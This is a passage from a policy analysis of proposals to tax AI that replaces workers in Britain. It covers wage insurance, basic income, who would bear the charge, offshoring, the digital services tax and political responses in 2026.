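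In the Falk and Tsoukalas model, wage insurance also reduces the need for a tax, because displaced workers keep spending. If the insurance replaces 60 percent of their lost income instead of 30 percent, the correcting tax falls from 35 to 20 percent of the wage.

#### Incentives to keep staff

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed incentives for companies to retain their workers. The incentive needed depends on the price of the AI. An incentive of £2,500 a year would bring the cost of employing the £35,000 clerk down to that of a £37,000 AI service. Matching the £2,600 software would take an incentive of £36,900, more than the clerk's salary.

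The government would also pay employers to keep many people whose jobs were safe. Suppose an employer with 100 clerks would otherwise dismiss 12 of them. An incentive of £2,500 for every clerk would cost £250,000, or about £20,800 for each job it saved. Limiting it to the 12 would be cheaper, but the employer would gain by saying that all 100 were at risk.

During the pandemic, Britain's furlough scheme covered 80 percent of wages, up to £2,500 a month, and cost about £70 billion. Paying employers to keep staff made sense because restaurants and shops were going to reopen. A clerk's form-filling will not come back once it has been automated, so an incentive to keep the clerk is useful mainly if the employer uses the time to train them for other work, as Conger says his company has done with some staff.

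#### Basic income and shared ownership

Rogelberg reported in February that the minister Jason Stockwood had called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI. Paying each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults £100 a week would cost about £286 billion a year before any savings on existing benefits. Wage insurance is far cheaper because it goes only to people who have lost pay, but a basic income also reaches people who have never had a job.

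Falk and Tsoukalas found that a basic income would not slow automation. Everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have a job, so dismissing a worker still reduces spending by as much as it would without one. Similarly, in Growiec and colleagues' model, a basic income does not change whether AI should be taxed or subsidized.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objected in Forward Future that Falk and Tsoukalas had assumed their conclusion by treating the payment as a constant. He argued that a secure income lets people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, so they would recover more of their lost pay. This is possible, but the research he cites on Alaska's annual payment to residents does not show it. That research found no effect on total employment and a rise in part-time work. Replacing unemployment benefits with a basic income could worsen the loss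 of spending, because a basic income does not rise when someone loses a job, as unemployment benefits do.

Santens has a better point about the purpose of the tax. He thinks automation, unlike pollution, does harm only under a system in which people lose their income when they lose their job. He would tax automation to share its gains and wants automation to proceed as fast as it safely can, whereas Radclyffe wants the charge to slow adoption.

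Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, would let companies avoid the tax if they shared the gains in other ways, such as offering a four-day week at full pay, cutting their prices or paying a dividend to displaced workers. The insurer whose software does 30 percent of its 100 clerks' work would otherwise need only 70 of them full-time. A four-day week would cut each clerk's hours by 20 percent, so the insurer could keep all 100 and still have some time to spare. Tax officials would have to check that the four-day week was real and that prices had fallen because of AI.

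Varoufakis (2024) would instead have large technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay everyone a dividend. He argues that taxpayers and users helped create the technology and have received nothing for it. Issuing shares would not make AI more expensive to use, so companies would keep adopting it just as quickly. However, the British government could not easily make American companies issue the shares, and the dividends might be small in the years when people first lost their jobs.

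#### Young people looking for a first job

Wage insurance and retention incentives do not help young people looking for a first office job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. These people have no previous salary to insure and no employer who could be paid to keep them. Slower adoption might preserve some junior posts, but a hiring subsidy would help more directly, without stopping companies from using AI where it saves them a lot of money.

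Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that workers should get help now, even though the scale of job losses is uncertain. Such support does not depend on a forecast, since a scheme that pays out only when people lose their jobs or some of their pay costs little if few of them do. A hiring subsidy costs money from the start, but it can be small. The smaller tax on AI would raise enough from one automated full-time job to exempt employers from National Insurance on two 22-year-olds who each earn £26,000.

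## Who would bear the charge and whether Britain could levy it alone

A charge on AI would leave somebody poorer, whatever the government did with the revenue. Economists use the term incidence for who bears a tax, which may not be the company that pays it. If the law charged a bank for using an AI agent, the bank might pass the cost on by demanding a lower price from the seller, raising customers' fees or holding down staff pay.

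In a competitive market, the side that can more easily go without the deal pays less of the tax. For a small tax, the rule is:

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

How a tax on computing is split between AI companies and their customers depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If a 1 percent price rise led companies to offer 4 percent more computing and customers to buy 1 percent less, customers would bear four-fifths of the tax. If the data centres were already full and companies could offer only 0.5 percent more, customers would bear a third. New data centres take years to build, so AI companies would probably bear more of the tax in its first years than later.

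### Who pays on the two-week job

That rule works for small taxes, but a charge on human-equivalent hours could be several times the price of the software. For the data-entry job, it is easier to ask who keeps the saving now. A minimum-wage clerk costs £1,067 for the two weeks, so a client will not pay more than that for the software and the charge together. The table compares two suppliers. One sells the software for £100 because competition keeps its price close to its costs, and the other sells it for £953, the price Radclyffe described for EA Global AI.

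| Supplier's price | Charge | Most the client would bear | Least the supplier would bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £246 | £246 | £0 |
| £953 | £246 | £114 | £132 |
| £100 | £953 | £953 | £0 |
| £953 | £953 | £114 | £839 |

The cheap supplier has little profit to give up, but its client saves £967 and can afford either charge. The expensive supplier has kept most of the saving, so it must cut its price or lose the sale. If the software replaced the £35,000 employee, who costs £1,519 for two weeks, even the expensive supplier could pass on the full £246.

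The AI model's developer would bear almost none of the charge. In the earlier example, the supplier spends £2 on tokens for this job, so even if the developer provided them free, the supplier would recover only £2 of the £246. The developer would lose money mainly when clients stopped using the software.

Kobie argued in TechFinitive that British businesses would pay the charge while the large technology companies still collected their fees, which she thought was why those companies liked the idea. Her argument holds arithmetically for cheap software, but less clearly for a developer that sells finished work directly and has few rivals. If that developer charged £900 for the data-entry job, it would have to absorb about £80 of the £246 charge to keep the customer. A developer with no close rival would also absorb part of a tax on its tokens, half of it in the simplest textbook case, because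 adding the full tax to the price would lose it too many sales.

### Customers, staff and shareholders

Suppose the insurer whose software does the work of 30 clerks has 200,000 policyholders, and the clerks all earned the minimum wage. Replacing them saves about £755,000 a year, or £3.77 a policy. The smaller charge would take 96p of that, and a charge equal to the full minimum wage would take £3.72. If every insurer had automated and competition had made them pass on the saving, policyholders would pay the charge through higher premiums. If the insurer had kept the saving as profit, its shareholders would pay.

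A company can pass on a cost more easily when all its competitors face the same one. British insurers mostly compete with each other for British drivers and homeowners. Conger's company, British Rototherm, sells industrial sensors in about 90 countries, competing with manufacturers that would not owe the charge. It could not raise its prices much, so its owners and staff would bear more of the charge.

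The charge would help some workers and hurt others. A clerk who kept a job because of the charge would gain, while an engineer whose AI tools became too expensive would produce less and might get a smaller pay rise. Research on ordinary business taxes suggests that the harm to wages can be large. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch (2018) found that workers bore about half of the cost of higher local business taxes in Germany through lower wages. Unlike those taxes, a charge on AI would also make workers cheaper relative to machines, so a smaller share of its cost could fall on wages.

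The Treasury might bear some of the cost too. If a profitable company could deduct the £246 as a business expense, it would pay about £61 less in corporation tax. Hospitals and councils would pay the charge out of public money, so the government would have to increase their budgets or accept reduced services.

### Buying the AI service from abroad

If only British suppliers had to pay, a Cardiff company could avoid the charge by ordering the same software from Dublin or San Francisco. EA Global AI would lose business to foreign sellers, and the clerks would still lose their work. The government could prevent this by charging the British user, wherever the supplier is based.

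VAT already works like this. When a British company buys £100 of consultancy from an Irish firm, the Irish firm adds no British VAT. Instead, under a rule called the reverse charge, the British company enters £20 on its own VAT return, as if it had sold the service to itself. A company that can reclaim VAT deducts the £20 on the same return, but an insurer usually has to pay most or all of it.

A charge on AI could extend the approach in the insurer's case to every business user. For the two-week job, the client would declare 75 human-equivalent hours and pay £246 whether the software ran in Newport or Virginia. The tax office could examine the client's contracts and payments without needing any power over the foreign supplier.

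A charge on AI users would still depend on the client declaring the right number of hours, and the best record of the work might be on a server abroad. It would also apply to far more businesses than a charge on AI sellers. Britain has more than two million VAT-registered businesses, many of them too small to employ a tax specialist. Exempting small users would spare them the paperwork but leave some automation untaxed.

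### Moving the whole activity abroad

The same insurer could instead close its claims-processing department and hire a contractor in another country, which would run the AI and send back decisions. The insurer would then be buying claims handling and would have no AI of its own to declare. The reverse charge would still collect VAT on the contractor's fee, but nothing for the AI hours used to process the claims.

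Suppose the contractor costs £300,000 a year more than running the software in Britain. If the software replaces 30 minimum-wage clerks, a charge at the full minimum wage would be about £744,000 a year, so the insurer would save £444,000 by moving. The smaller charge would be about £192,000, which is less than the extra cost of the contractor, so the insurer would stay. A lower rate therefore gives companies less reason to leave, which is an advantage whatever the right price for lost work is.

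Kobie compared this with car manufacturing, which she wrote would have moved overseas even faster if the government had discouraged robots in factories. Office work may be easier to move than a car factory. A company that sent claims processing abroad in 2005 had to find and train hundreds of people there, but an AI agent needs no local workforce. If the work moved, the people in Cardiff who check the agent's drafts might lose their jobs, so the charge could eliminate some of the jobs that automation had left.

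Some work is harder to move abroad. A care home has to be near its residents, and regulators expect a bank or insurer to remain responsible for work it outsources. Data protection rules restrict where some personal information can go. But some insurers routed services for British customers through associated companies abroad to reclaim VAT, until the government changed the rules in 2019.

Britain could tax the contractor's AI only as part of the imported service. The carbon border adjustment mechanism, which starts in January 2027, will similarly tax the emissions from making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. But a steelworks can measure the fuel it burns, whereas a foreign contractor would have to estimate how long British clerks would have taken to process each claim, and British inspectors would have to check the estimate. They would have to check similar estimates for every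 imported product whose maker used AI in its offices, including the sensors that compete with British Rototherm's.

Tax experts disagree about how much international agreement such taxes need. Bastani told Transformer that unless governments coordinated higher taxes on capital, investment would move elsewhere, and he did not expect them to coordinate. Bogenschneider thought coordination was unnecessary, because countries with high taxes already have a lot of investment and companies that reinvest can deduct the cost. Both were discussing taxes on capital, which a company can avoid by building its data centre in another country. Moving the data centre would not avoid a charge on British users, but those users would have a reason to move the work abroad.

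### The digital services tax

The nearest British precedent is the digital services tax. Since April 2020, large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces have paid 2 percent of the revenue they earn from British users. The tax applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million a year in revenue worldwide from these activities, including more than £25 million from British users. The first £25 million of revenue from British users is exempt.

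The digital services tax raised £358 million in its first year and about £800 million in 2024–25. Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), an open letter to the Prime Minister and Chancellor, gives a forecast of over £5 billion for this Parliament. It also reports a Treasury finding that the tax has little error or fraud and costs very little to run. Only 18 corporate groups paid it in the first year, and they already recorded their revenue. A charge on human-equivalent hours would have more payers, and they would not already have records of those hours.

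British customers paid much of the tax. Amazon raised the fees it charged independent British sellers by 2 percent, so a £15 commission became £15.30, and Google added 2 percent to the price of advertisements shown in Britain. This supports Kobie's view that large technology companies can pass a tax on to their customers. The published fees do not show how much those sellers recovered from shoppers, or how many advertisers negotiated discounts elsewhere.

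The tax has also put Britain under pressure from the United States, where most of the companies that pay it are based. In April, Donald Trump threatened to "impose a big tariff on the UK" because of it (Lacey, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, 2026). Two months later, he threatened a 100 percent tariff on every country with such a tax (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026). British business groups warned that a trade dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*, 2026).

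By August the government was willing to reconsider its digital services tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, described this as a concession after the Trump administration said its tariff threat was "not a bluff". Britain sold about £59 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, over seventy times what the tax raised that year, so a chancellor who defended the tax would risk a lot of trade for modest revenue. Canada had cancelled its version in June 2025, when Trump broke off trade talks over it. But other countries have kept their taxes, and according to the open letter, Italy and Malaysia have raised their rates or widened their taxes.

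The letter of 21 September calls on Britain to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. This would be much simpler than counting hours, but it would do little to slow adoption, because 2 percent of the £100 data-entry job is £2. EA Global AI would probably owe nothing, because the tax applies to companies with hundreds of millions of pounds in revenue.

A charge on British users might provoke less opposition from the United States, since a Cardiff insurer, for example, would pay the same rate on British and American software. But American companies make most of the leading models, and a charge at the full minimum wage would cut their sales far more than a 2 percent tax would. The United States could object to those lost sales even if British users paid the charge.

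### What Wales could do

Radclyffe made his proposal to BBC Wales a few days before an election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, but the Senedd cannot introduce it. The Senedd controls council tax, business rates and Welsh taxes on property purchases and landfill, and it sets part of Welsh residents' income tax. It has also let councils charge visitors for overnight stays. The UK Parliament in Westminster controls National Insurance, VAT, corporation tax and the minimum wage.

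The Senedd could create a new national tax only if both Houses of Parliament and the Senedd itself approved an order giving it the power. The Welsh government tested this process with a proposed tax on vacant land. It formally asked for the power in 2020 and still did not have it four years later. Even with Westminster's consent, a charge that applied only in Wales would be easy to avoid, because a company in Cardiff could move the work to an office in Bristol.

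Wales would nevertheless lose some of the revenue. Its government receives 10p of every pound a Welsh resident earns in the basic-rate band, so it would lose £2,243 a year if the £35,000 clerk in Cardiff stopped working, and about £22 million a year if ten thousand such clerks did. The UK government adjusts its grant to Wales to reflect how income tax revenue grows in England and Northern Ireland. If AI reduced earnings equally everywhere, that adjustment would make up for most of the loss. If Radclyffe is right that cities like Cardiff will suffer more than London, Wales would bear the difference.

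The Welsh government has a few relevant powers. It could raise business rates on data centres in Wales, a small version of the data-centre tax that Kobie suggested, but offices in Cardiff can use software that runs on computers outside Wales. It could also spend more on training and adopt its own rules for using AI in Welsh public services.

The parties' promises in May were mostly of that kind. According to Thomas, Welsh Labour wanted to use AI to cut bureaucracy, and it offered a grant scheme and a Responsible AI Charter. It also pointed to the AI Growth Zones planned for Wales. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, promised a national development agency to support digital skills and wanted AI adoption to be "worker led". The Welsh Conservatives wanted AI to "enhance rather than replace human work". Reform UK supported AI in public services only where it was "proven to be safe and effective".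 None of these positions included a charge on AI.

Plaid Cymru won the most seats on 7 May, with Reform UK second, and Plaid's leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, became First Minister. A worker-led approach could give employees a say before their employer automates their jobs, but it would not give Wales the "lever" Radclyffe wanted, which only Westminster can provide.

### Robot taxes in European and British politics

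Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, made the best-known attempt to put a robot tax on a legislature's agenda. In 2016 she drafted a report on how the law should treat robots, including who is liable for accidents. It also raised the possibility of taxing companies on the work of their robots to support or retrain people who lost their jobs.

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution based on Delvaux's report by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but it rejected the tax and removed a passage asking governments to consider a basic income. Delvaux was disappointed that her opponents had refused to deal with the possible effects on jobs. A vote for the tax would not have created one, because the resolution was not binding and EU tax laws need every member government's agreement.

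Later that year, newspapers reported that Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour Party, wanted to tax companies that used robots and spend the money on retraining. In a speech to the Co-operative Party that October, he emphasised ownership instead, suggesting that the people who work with robots should own and control them. Labour did not promise a robot tax at the 2019 election.

James Reed, who runs the recruitment firm Reed, revived the idea in June 2026, a few weeks after Radclyffe's interview. Keir Starmer was about to leave office, and in *Tax the robots to fix our jobs crisis*, Reed (2026) urged his successor to tax technology rather than people. He also wanted the government to reverse the 2025 rise in employer National Insurance and reconsider future increases in the National Living Wage, which he thought had discouraged hiring. To pay for this, he would end the "triple lock",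 which raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent.

Reed also argued for a tax in a BBC interview quoted in GMX's *Employment expert calls for robot tax to protect human jobs from AI*. He complained that Britain taxes employers who hire young people to collect glasses in beer gardens, while companies spend more and more on AI tokens without a similar tax. He said that "taxation follows wealth", so it should follow wealth to the robots. This is closer to Radclyffe's June argument about lost revenue than to his May plan to gain time. Both men support a tax, but Reed's business earns money when employers hire people and Radclyffe's when they automate.

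Jason Stockwood, a Labour peer, said as investment minister in January 2026 that he wanted to combine basic income with retraining so that people in declining industries had a "soft landing". People in government were discussing the idea, but it was not official policy.

No British party, union or official body appears to have adopted a charge on AI labour. Daniel Kebede, the general secretary of the National Education Union, signed the September letter about the digital services tax, but that tax is on technology companies' revenue and isn't linked to the work that AI replaces. The closest Parliament has come is Neil Duncan-Jordan's question about charging the equivalent of National Insurance on AI agents, an idea the Treasury rejected.

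Ansell's token tax is associated with a more influential organisation, IPPR. The National quotes him as wanting to capture part of the value that AI models create, so the tax would not depend on how many jobs they replace. IPPR itself called for a "new fiscal contract" that would move more of the tax burden from work to wealth and property.

The Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey went further than Radclyffe by calling for a pause in AI development, but his reason was to prevent "reckless" development rather than to slow job losses. Alencar (2026), in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*, reported that Davey wanted a global agency, possibly based in Britain, to do this. If companies paused development of more powerful models, they could still automate offices with the ones they already have.

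### What the government has done since May

The Treasury told the BBC in May that it would monitor AI's effects through a new institute, and it launched the AI Economics Institute on 8 June. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says that more than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share what they learn about AI use across the economy. The institute will also explore which tax and employment records HM Revenue and Customs and the ONS could provide.

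These sources could help show how many jobs disappear when companies automate, which is the question Radclyffe's proposal raises. Payroll records would show whether a company's staff had shrunk, and the AI companies' records would show what its software was doing. But the institute is "not a policy-setting body", so it could report a crisis without the power to respond.

Its chair is Simon Johnson, the economist who called a tax on computing a sensible way to slow automation. His appointment puts someone sympathetic to the idea close to the Treasury, but it does not make such a tax government policy.

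Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer, set up an AI Taskforce in July under Lord Vallance. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the taskforce's purpose as improving public services and increasing growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet.

At Labour's autumn conference, Burnham promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code on AI. Narayan, when asked about legislation on the most advanced models, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He was talking about safety, but a charge on AI work would also need an act of Parliament.

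In late October, shortly before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £600 million for AI and promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind". *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the largest share would go on security, including £165 million for a biosecurity programme. The AI Economics Institute would get an extra £23 million over three years, under 4 percent of the package. Days before the announcement, Barclays had said it would cut 5,000 jobs in an efficiency drive that involved AI. Narayan had also warned, much as Radclyffe had in his June column, that Britain must not repeat the painful transition of the Industrial Revolution.

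Healey's package spent money on AI without charging companies for using it. In his *Budget 2026 speech*, he defended the rejection of broad-based tax rises by saying that families and businesses needed "breathing space". According to Tax Justice UK, the Budget as a whole will raise an extra £6.5 billion a year by 2030–31, which the group considered far too little for the government's ambitions. To raise as much, the smaller charge on AI would have to apply to about a million automated full-time jobs, and companies would have to keep using the software and not move the work abroad.

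By December, Burnham was taking AI more seriously. He told a parliamentary committee that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI Minister in the Cabinet" and was now extremely relieved that he had. In *What's Plan B?*, Freedman (2026) cites reports of a "last minute scramble" to add AI policies to the government's ten-year plan. He also describes a Government Office for Science scenario in which, by 2030, only half the workers replaced by AI find new jobs. Freedman thinks youth unemployment could then reach 30 to 40 percent.

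Liz Kendall, a former cabinet minister for technology, wrote the same week that AI's effect on jobs was arguably a more immediate concern than its existential risks. She pointed out that Alan Milburn, in his recent report on youth unemployment, assumes there will be plenty of jobs for young people. Milburn accepts that AI could change this, but his report has no plan in case it does.
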